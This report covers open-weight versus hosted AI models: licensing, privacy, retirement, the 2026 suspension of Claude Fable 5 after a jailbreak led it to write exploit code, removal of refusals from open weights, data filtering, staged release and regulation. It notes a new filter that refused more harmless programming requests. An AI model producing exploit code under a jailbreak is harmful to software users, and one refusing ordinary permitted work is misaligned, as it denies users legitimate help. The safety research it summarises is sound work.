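In their policies, Anthropic and Google also forbid customers from using the models' answers to train competing models. A shop can have Claude write its product descriptions, but a start-up may not train a general assistant on Claude's answers and sell it. It is less clear whether a company may use the answers to train a small model for one narrow task, so a cautious company will ask for permission.

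Open-weight licences differ on whether users may train other models on a model's outputs. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed this. Meta at first forbade it for Llama, then allowed it from version 3.1, provided the new model's name begins with "Llama".

Open weights give people the most freedom in fine-tuning. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, wanted a model that was good at Bulgarian, a language with too few speakers to matter much to American companies. It trained Google's open-weight Gemma 2 on about 100 billion more tokens, 85 billion of them Bulgarian. INSAIT did not need Google to approve the project or consider it profitable. Bulgarian schools and public agencies can run the resulting model, BgGPT, themselves.

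A fine-tuning service for a hosted model could do part of this work, but the provider would choose which models to offer, set the price and keep the resulting weights. Training on 100 billion tokens is also far beyond the few thousand examples that customers usually send to such services.

Speakers of neglected languages also tend to pay more for hosted models priced by the token, and they often get worse answers. In 2023, researchers found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another, because tokenizers, which split text into tokens, are built mainly from text in English and other common languages. Developers using an open-weight model can replace its tokenizer and retrain the model to use the new one, though this takes a lot of skill and computing power.

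### Who sees the data

A provider's right to use its customers' data often depends on what they pay. Google uses requests and answers from the free tier of its Gemini API to improve its products, but not those from paying customers. A student without a credit card therefore gives up more privacy than a paying company, and also lacks access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the free tier excludes.

Anthropic keeps Claude app users' conversations for up to five years if they let it train on them, and normally for 30 days if they do not. It stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, trading some privacy for safety, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this has "real costs for us with customers".

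Customers can also pay to choose where the provider processes their data. Anthropic charges 10% extra to keep the processing in the United States, which would raise the software company's Fable bill from $1,600 to $1,760.

A court order can prevent a provider from keeping its promises about data storage. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit. The order remained in force until September and mostly affected people who had nothing to do with the case.

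An open-weight model gives full privacy only to people who run it themselves. A doctor who uses K3 through a host sends patients' details to that host, just as a doctor who uses Claude through Anthropic sends them to Anthropic. But the doctor using K3 can pick a host in their own country that stores nothing. With Claude, the choice is limited to Anthropic and the cloud companies it works with.

### How long access lasts

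Providers retire old models to free their chips for newer ones. *Anthropic API Pricing*, an unofficial price list, gave 15 June 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, about 13 months after their release. Anthropic still listed prices for both that November, so some customers may have kept access. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. In 2025 it also committed to keeping the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. Customers cannot use a preserved model, but the company could make it available again.

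Sixty days is enough time to change a model's name in a program, but it may not be enough for a hospital, which has to check that the new model is as reliable as the old one on the hospital's own cases.

Researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a model that has been withdrawn. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, the model family behind the first GitHub Copilot. About a hundred research papers had used it. After protests, OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers. Users also get attached to particular models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so many people complained that the company restored the old model for paying users within days.

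Downloaded weights have no retirement date, so a laboratory can repeat an experiment in ten years if it keeps the weights and software that can run them. Users who depend on a host have less certain access, because the host will drop an old model when too few customers want it. Those users must then find another host or pay for their own hardware, which for K3 could raise their costs from a few hundred dollars a month to tens of thousands.

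### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government forced the most abrupt withdrawal of a frontier model so far. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and received an order from the Department of Commerce at 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that the order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required an export licence before any foreign person could use either model.

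The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known case in which the US government used export controls against a particular frontier model.

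Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic and from reports of official letters. Anthropic said the same day that the order gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. It understood that someone had got Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, also report that White House officials worried about people bypassing the models' safeguards.

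On 30 June, Anthropic gave a fuller account. The order had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When it repeated the work in Amazon's report, all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. This argument about marginal risk is strong if the tests were fair, but it does not fully answer the government's worry, because a method that produced harmless results in one report might have worked on more dangerous requests. Officials had had only three days to check whether it did.

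Anthropic also objected to the government's standard, arguing that no provider can prevent every jailbreak and that hardly any frontier model could stay on sale if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall it. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a law with clear technical criteria and a transparent process.

A nationality rule was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because it would not have stopped an American criminal who knew the method. A request to block the method, or to suspend the model briefly while government experts tested it, would have addressed the stated problem more directly.

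Three days after the shutdown, about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter urging the government to reverse it. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* names Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security among the signatories. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Security experts who use such models are well placed to judge the harm to defenders, but they also had an interest in getting the models back.

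Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the shutdown, and pointed to the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose by 33%.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 initially returned only to the approved US organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests from ordinary users than before.

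Anthropic made several promises to the government as well:

- It will give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- It will tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help write common security standards for all developers.

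According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The company describes its commitments as voluntary and partly a continuation of earlier work, but it made them while its best product was off the market, so it was not in a strong position to refuse.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could find the method. By Anthropic's account, the method in Amazon's report would score very low on the first of these. An agreed scale might have prevented the suspension, or at least given both sides specific criteria to discuss.

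### The power to withdraw a model

If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the government feared, the suspension would have been a success. Anthropic disabled Fable everywhere at once, then restored it with the new filter in place for every user. It could have done neither if it had published the model's weights.

The same power hurts people who depend on a model. A company that had built Fable 5 into its customer service on Wednesday had to replace it on Friday evening, whether or not it had any foreign staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that some companies may not know they are exposed, because software they bought may use the model or automatically switch to the newest version. It advises companies to find every such connection and to record when they stopped using the model and what replaced it.

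A customer can reduce this risk without giving up hosted models. Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, so a company that had tested it as a substitute could have switched within minutes. A model from a second provider would also have helped, but perhaps less than expected. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An open-weight model on the company's own servers would have been the safest backup, as Hugging Face found the following month when it needed one to investigate an attack.

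The value of the power to withdraw a model depends a good deal on who holds it and how predictably they use it. Customers have some work to do when a provider gives them 60 days' notice that it is retiring a model. If a government instead orders a withdrawal on a Friday evening without explanation, they learn to keep a model that nobody else can switch off. Careless use therefore weakens the power as a safety control, because later safety measures on hosted models will not reach customers who have their own.

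Governments can also restrict access to open-weight models. According to The Next Web, the White House accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to build K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. If the United States imposed them, American hosts would probably have to stop selling access to K3, and most of its American users would lose access about as quickly as Fable's users did. A bank with its own copy might have to delete it to comply, though downloaded copies would still work for anyone who ignored the sanctions.

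## Ways of publishing weights at lower risk

Sanctions cannot change what copies of Kimi K3 that others hold do, though they may oblige a bank to delete its own. A developer that wants to publish weights and still limit the harm has to take most of its precautions before publishing them. It can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, try to make the safeguards in the weights harder to remove, or widen access slowly enough to learn from each step.

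### What still works after a download

Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai prepared several layers of protection for GLM-5.3, the open-weight model it announced in August 2026: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can enforce screening and monitoring only where it runs the model itself. The training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets it too, but they can try to undo it.

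Tse and colleagues recommend publishing a filter with the weights, even though attackers can leave it out, because it prevents accidents, deters unskilled users and gives companies a starting point for their own protections. For example, a school that installs the model for its pupils would probably leave the filter on.

People can remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Before deciding what size of model to train, a developer should therefore consider how dangerous the model would be without its refusals.

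Some measures help after publication but do not prevent misuse. A developer can mark the weights so that investigators can recognise an altered copy, though a skilled person can remove the mark. Model libraries such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can take down harmful versions. But according to Tse and colleagues, restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version, and a library cannot control files on a private disk.

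### Filtering the training data

A language model knows about viruses because its training text contains papers and textbooks about them. A developer can remove the most dangerous of these documents before training, but nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents by hand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a cheap way to do it in two steps:

1. **Keyword search.** A language model drew up a list of telling words from 24,453 specialised biology documents. A program then searched the training text and passed every document with fewer than two of these words. About 92% of the documents passed.
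2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on 198,184 examples, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain dangerous material. The program removed those that scored above a set limit.

The second step is necessary because a word such as "pathogen" also appears in harmless text such as hospital leaflets. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips.

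O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, or 8.42% of those in the main stage of training.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that are harmless in themselves but closely related to weapons work. The original test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version that measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the choices side by side. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores on general knowledge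 and common sense.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Removing a model's refusals only gives access to knowledge that is already in the weights. If the model never learned a subject, someone who wants that knowledge from it has to collect suitable texts and train the model on them, much as the developer would have done.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by further training their filtered models on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. After 10,000 training steps, the models still substantially resisted relearning the material. In earlier research, safeguards added to finished models had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The effect of filtering also survived ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text, so a company that adapts such a model to its own documents does not accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge.

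This is a large improvement over older methods, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental rate of $3 an hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss had millions of dollars. A larger model would cost more to retrain, and finding the right texts takes expertise, but *Deep Ignorance* does not show that filtering would stop a well-funded group. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the work too laborious for most people.

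O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach a model false information about dangerous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents to include errors and mixed these versions into the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

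### The limits of filtering

Users can put information that was filtered out of a model's training data back into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model with a search tool can find such texts itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with the same search tool could read the texts without a model's help. That is convincing for a fact stated in one abstract, but less so when a very capable model can combine dozens of papers and explain them to a beginner.

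Filtering also depends on a clear boundary between dangerous and useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from several experiments that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics within a field or general behaviour such as abusive language. They leave open whether it can limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this may achieve less than the same step would in biology if training a model to program well also teaches it to break programs. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of turning flaws into attacks, although both models learned from the same pre-training text. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training.

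Filtering has had mixed results outside research models. Casper and colleagues report that one form of it was ineffective for gpt-oss. They cannot say exactly why, because model cards often leave out how much data a developer removed and how much computing power it used to find that data. Larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so the good result there may not carry over. A faulty filter is also expensive at that size, because the developer may not discover it until the end of a training run and might have to start again.

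Strict filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* found little loss in high-school and college biology. But its test of general abilities left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the filtered material, so it could not measure how much less useful the model would be to a virologist.

### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Developers can also try to protect a model after they have trained it. Tamper-resistant training aims to embed a safeguard so deeply that removing it takes nearly as much work as training a new model. "Unlearning" methods try to delete particular knowledge from a finished model and leave the rest intact. Either would be valuable to a developer that discovers a dangerous ability too late to filter the training data.

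Neither tamper resistance nor unlearning has a good record so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Tse and colleagues summarise it, calls tamper resistance promising but hard to achieve robustly. Unlearning has tended to hide knowledge rather than delete it. Tse and colleagues also warn that common tests can make these protections look more durable than they are, so a developer that relies on those tests may publish a model with too much confidence.

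Safeguards added after pretraining can still complement filtering of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues combined their filter with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects. Unlike filtering alone, circuit breaking made the models worse at using dangerous information supplied in a prompt. However, circuit breaking alone wore off quickly under fine-tuning, while filtering lasted longer. The combination did best overall, but none of the models withstood every attack in the study.

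Another idea is to encrypt the weights and let the model run only with a key from an authorised party. According to Tse and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated this for a frontier model. If it worked, the developer could refuse the key, so users would lose the permanent access that attracts many of them to open weights.

### Modular training

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers whom the developer might trust with it. Modular training is meant to avoid this by training the model on the dangerous subject but confining that knowledge to a separate part of the network. The developer can then publish the model without that part and keep the complete version for approved users.

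In an experiment that Anthropic published in December 2025, researchers trained a model on English Wikipedia and reserved some of its weights for biology. When the text was about biology, training changed only the reserved weights, which the researchers later deleted. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. Reserving weights also handled mislabeled documents better than data filtering did. But the model had only 254 million weights, about one eleven-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

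AE Studio, an American software company that also does safety research, worked with Anthropic on another study, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026). Its method separates selected abilities into modules during pre-training, so a developer can withhold them at release. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic that month, mentioned the work as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

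Withholding the module that contains dangerous knowledge is appealing for biology, where the people who need that knowledge are few and fairly easy to identify. It would be harder to do for hacking, because a developer would have to decide which programming knowledge belongs in the module and might end up publishing a model that writes poor code. The developer would also have to guard the complete version against theft.

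### Staged release and GPT-2

Even a careful developer can misjudge what a model will do when other people use it. Staged release lets the developer see what happens at each step before taking the next.

The best-known early case of releasing weights in stages is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating other people, so it first published only a version with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November.

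OpenAI spent the nine months before releasing the full GPT-2 model on tests. It shared the larger versions with several universities and built a program to detect the model's writing, which recognised about 95% of texts from the full model. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the texts, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version already in circulation. OpenAI had also found no strong evidence of misuse by then, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

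Releasing GPT-2 in stages was sensible because each published version gave evidence about the next larger one, although the model was weak by today's standards and many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger. But OpenAI could not stop others from building similar models. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. People would therefore have had a very similar model even if OpenAI had stopped at the third step.

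### The release of GLM-5.3

GPT-2's stages were models of different sizes, and anyone could download each one. Z.ai kept GLM-5.3 the same and changed who could use it:

- On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced the model, published its test scores and let selected security partners try it in controlled environments.
- Over the next two weeks, it continued its safety evaluation and widened access, including through its API.
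- On 28 August, it announced that anyone could download the weights.

(The Italian company blog noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the files to 25 August.)

According to Li Zixuan of Z.ai, cited in IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company added two weeks of evaluation before publishing GLM-5.3's weights because the model had advanced cybersecurity abilities. According to the model card, these abilities "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. This wording makes the abilities sound more accidental than they were, since Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately had the model practise finding flaws. Z.ai may have meant the model to find flaws without expecting it to become so good at exploiting them.

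Its published scores support the second half of that reading.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks on real flaws) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed with a six-hour limit) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

Kimi K3 is the most useful comparison for marginal risk because anyone could already download it. GLM-5.3 was only slightly better than Kimi K3 at finding flaws but nearly twice as good at turning them into attacks, where it was still well behind Fable 5. Nobody outside Z.ai had verified the results when Baptista and Chen reported them. Z.ai also adjusted ExploitGym's six-hour limit for the speed of each model it tested, so the limit is not six hours of clock time, and noze notes that Fable's figure apparently comes from elsewhere.

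Two weeks gave the partners a short head start. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that included the Linux kernel. Some of the software's makers may have known about the flaws before August. For the rest, two weeks was very little time to get fixes to customers.

Z.ai also promised to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, but it can enforce this only on its own servers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the measures as temporary guardrails, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register for their strongest security models. Copies of GLM-5.3 spread quickly. By 2 September, noze counted more than 94,000 downloads of the original and 74,544 of one set of compressed versions, which need less memory.

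Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory before Z.ai had publicly justified a delay in publishing weights on safety grounds. This is progress, though Concordia AI isn't a neutral judge because it has since worked with Z.ai on a risk framework. A staged release protects people only if a bad result can stop it, but Z.ai gave an approximate publication date when it announced the model, and the model card doesn't include the results of the two weeks of evaluation.

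### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework, published in November 2026, cites GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Its central claim is that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A provider's controls reduce the risk of a hosted model, but they don't apply when someone else runs the weights on their own computer. Publishing the weights also gives every kind of user access at once.

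Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four factors:

- **Deployment environment** means where and under what conditions people will run the model, including which laws apply and whether anyone supervises its use.
- **Threat source** means who or what could cause harm. This includes accidents as well as attackers, who range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources like a developer's own.
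- **Enabling capability** means what the model can do. For open weights, developers must judge the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model by altering it, rather than how it behaves when they publish it.
- **Societal resilience** means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through good computer security or checks on orders for custom DNA.

The first three factors determine how much danger a release creates. If that danger is more than the fourth factor can absorb, the model has crossed the threshold. The developer then puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It may publish a green model in full, with ordinary documentation and some follow-up. A yellow model calls for a restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or a hosted version while the developer considers publishing the weights. The developer must suspend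 or postpone the release of a red model, which has crossed a "red line" for unacceptable harm in a field such as hacking or biology.

Suppose a developer has built a programming model with 300 billion weights. The model completes 5% of a set of simulated attacks with its refusals in place, and 30% after the developer's testers alter it as an attacker might.

| Factor | As a hosted model | As an open-weight model |
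|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The developer's servers, with filters and records | Anything from a hospital to a criminal's private server |
| Threat source | People who can get an account and avoid detection | Anyone who can rent a server, perhaps with a copy that someone else has altered |
| Enabling capability | About 5% of the attacks, and more after a jailbreak | 30% of the attacks |
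| Societal resilience | Large companies repair flaws in days, many hospitals in months | The same |

The developer might reasonably decide that it can host this model safely but that the open-weight version belongs in the yellow zone. It offers the model through an API and gives early access to companies that make hospital software. After four months, these companies have fixed most of the flaws the model can find, and the hospitals have installed the fixes. The altered model still completes 30% of the simulated attacks, but far fewer attacks would work on real hospitals. The developer now moves the open-weight version to the green zone and publishes the weights.

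If the model's dangerous ability were in biology, four months would make much less difference. Hospitals cannot install a defence against a new virus, so the model's rating would probably stay yellow or turn red.

The example also shows that a restricted period helps if the developer finds and fixes a problem before publishing the weights, if defenders use the time to prepare, or if tests show that the original risk estimate was too high. If none of these happens, hosting the model for some months only delays the risk.

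The framework has no formula or separate tests for the four factors, and recommends "a holistic judgment" of them together. Another developer could look at the same hospitals, decide that four months was not enough, and keep the model in the yellow zone. The framework also omits GLM-5.3's zone, which would have shown readers how its own co-author applied the rules.

Z.ai is known for publishing weights, so it benefits from a framework under which most models can eventually be released openly. That is a reason to read the zones with some suspicion, especially since the developer does the classifying. But the lower threshold works against Z.ai's interest, because it makes releases like its own harder to justify. The framework also requires a worst-case test of altered models before every open release and full access for auditors. Outside critics can hold Z.ai to those requirements more easily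 than to its judgement about society's resilience.

### Gated download

Developers can also give vetted users the weights themselves. On Hugging Face, a developer can put a model behind a page where visitors log in, read the conditions and apply for approval. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* is a demonstration of such a page, based on the form for GLM-5.3's security partners, with a person reviewing each application. Approved users could study, alter and run the model privately, which an API does not let them do.

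The main objection to vetted access is that approved users can share the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them on an internet forum, where anyone could download them. Meta had vetted applicants by their academic work, which is weak evidence of how carefully they guard a file. Limiting access to a few dozen users may prevent a leak for the weeks of a staged release. A developer that approves thousands should expect a leak and ask whether it would be willing to publish the weights openly.

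GLM-5.3's licence lets anyone download the model, but a company with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before it sells access to the model. Kimi K3's licence has a similar clause, but GLM-5.3's revenue threshold is 500 times as high, and it requires a security review instead of a commercial agreement. Reviewing hosts makes sense because most people will use a model this large through one. But the threshold exempts smaller hosts, which may be less able to detect misuse than a company such as Microsoft. The licence for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such clause.

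### Delayed publication

A developer can also offer a model only as a hosted service for a fixed time, then let anyone download the weights. In August 2025, for example, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Elon Musk described as the company's best model of 2024. By then xAI had newer models to sell, so it gave up little business. The delay gives defenders months to prepare before users can download a permanent copy.

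Delaying the release of weights by some months helps most against hacking, because companies can use the time to repair the flaws that the model finds. The benefit depends largely on whether defenders have access to the model, or one like it, during the delay. Without access, they may not learn about the flaws until attackers do.

A developer could use a delay before publishing weights to measure the risk of biological misuse properly. If the risk turns out to be high, waiting longer will not help unless governments and DNA manufacturers improve their defences in the meantime.

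Supporters of open weights object that a delay seriously disadvantages honest users. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company would have to use an older model for months, while large firms and vetted partners use the new one. Another developer may also publish an equally capable model during that time, as happened with GPT-2, and then the delay no longer protects anyone. The length of the delay should therefore depend on what others have already published and how fast defenders are working, which a developer cannot know when it announces a release date.

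## What governments have done about open and closed models

A developer that holds back its weights for four months cannot make its rivals do the same, but a government can impose one rule on every developer in its territory. Governments have little power over developers abroad or people who already have the weights. They have based their rules on the form of release, a model's abilities, its country of origin, or a combination of these. The table gives the last recorded step for each of the main measures.

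| Measure | Status | What decides whether it applies | Effect on a copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | In force since August 2025 | Form of release, since open-source models escape some duties | None |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 | Ability, usually judged by the computation used in training | None, though the developer may have to stop distributing the model |
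| US ban on business use of Chinese open-weight models | Under discussion in July 2026; no ban by mid-October | Country of origin and form of release | Law-abiding companies would have to stop using it |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (US) | Passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 | Country of origin and form of release | None |
| Audits of large frontier developers (US) | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Ability and the developer's revenue | None |
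| Limits on renting advanced chips (US) | In force since 16 November 2026 | Country of the customer | None, since the rule aims at the training of later models |
| Export catalogue (China) | Draft; companies must already register exports | Ability, size and training data, with easier licences for open release | None, since published technology is exempt |

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

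The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties and from the need for a representative. The rationale is that people who can inspect a model and read about its design already have much of the information these documents would provide. The copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory because published weights reveal little about the training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. These requirements are looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, but the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement for particular uses. Kimi K3's terms for large hosts would probably disqualify it.

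K3 probably could not use the exemption anyway, because it does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users. A common estimate of the computation is six times the weights used per token, times the number of training tokens. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would reach the limit at about 16 trillion tokens:

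6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

Moonshot AI trained the smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so it very likely used enough for K3 to cross the line.

Developers of these models must test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act does not exempt open models from these duties, because publishing a model's weights does not show that anyone has tested it. Problems may also be harder to correct after an open release, according to the Act. Developers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the limit, which can be well before they publish it.

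Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order its developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

If the European Commission ordered Google to withdraw a version of Gemini, Europeans would lose it within hours. If it ordered Moonshot AI to withdraw K3, the company could stop offering the model in Europe but could not recall copies already downloaded. The EU AI Act also would not usually treat someone who removes a model's refusals as a new developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the computation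 used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

The European rules therefore have most of their effect before a model is published, on companies that want to sell in Europe. A developer can also exclude Europe in its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4. If a European company then builds the model into a product, the guidelines generally treat that company as the model's developer, which is a heavy burden for a company that did not train it.

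### American policy before Kimi K3

The United States has no comparable law. In 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to study open weights. The NTIA's July 2024 report found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. The agency advised the government to monitor the risks, test models and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

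In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights because American export law generally does not cover technology that anyone can already obtain. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went beyond the NTIA's advice and encouraged open-weight models. It let developers decide how to release their models and did not restrict what they could publish. It also promised to help start-ups and academics get computing power, and called for CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

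### The dispute of July 2026

Officials began to reconsider after Moonshot AI introduced K3 on 16 July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, reports that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, both to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and to preserve the American lead. Officials also weighed sanctions over distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

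On 24 July, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, posted "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter from about 25 companies and groups. Microsoft's copy now lists more than 250 signatories. Google and OpenAI abstained at first but signed that weekend.

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It asks policymakers to:

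- give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power;
- pay for shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models";
- deal with unlawful copying from closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures, without restricting distillation in general.

The letter does not mention China, although Chinese models had caused the dispute. It also does not commit anyone to publishing weights, so Google and OpenAI could sign it and keep their best models private. Its weakest point is the request that protections respond to "real and demonstrated harms", because a rule that waits for harm will come too late for the open-weight model that caused it.

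Anthropic did not sign. Dario Amodei, replying for the company, agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He opposed a ban and asked for three other measures.

The first measure was to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to build stronger models than the United States. The second was to act against industrial-scale distillation, which takes less computing power than training from scratch and so weakens the chip controls. The third was to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, exempting weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities.

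Both sides had money at stake. More open-weight models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, and Forlini notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Nvidia's big customers, are trying to rely on it less. Replit, which signed the letter, builds its service on other companies' models and told Forlini that Chinese models could push prices down. OpenAI sells hosted models and would gain from a ban on cheap rivals, but it may have been more worried about officials deciding which models companies can offer. It had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, weeks after the order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market.

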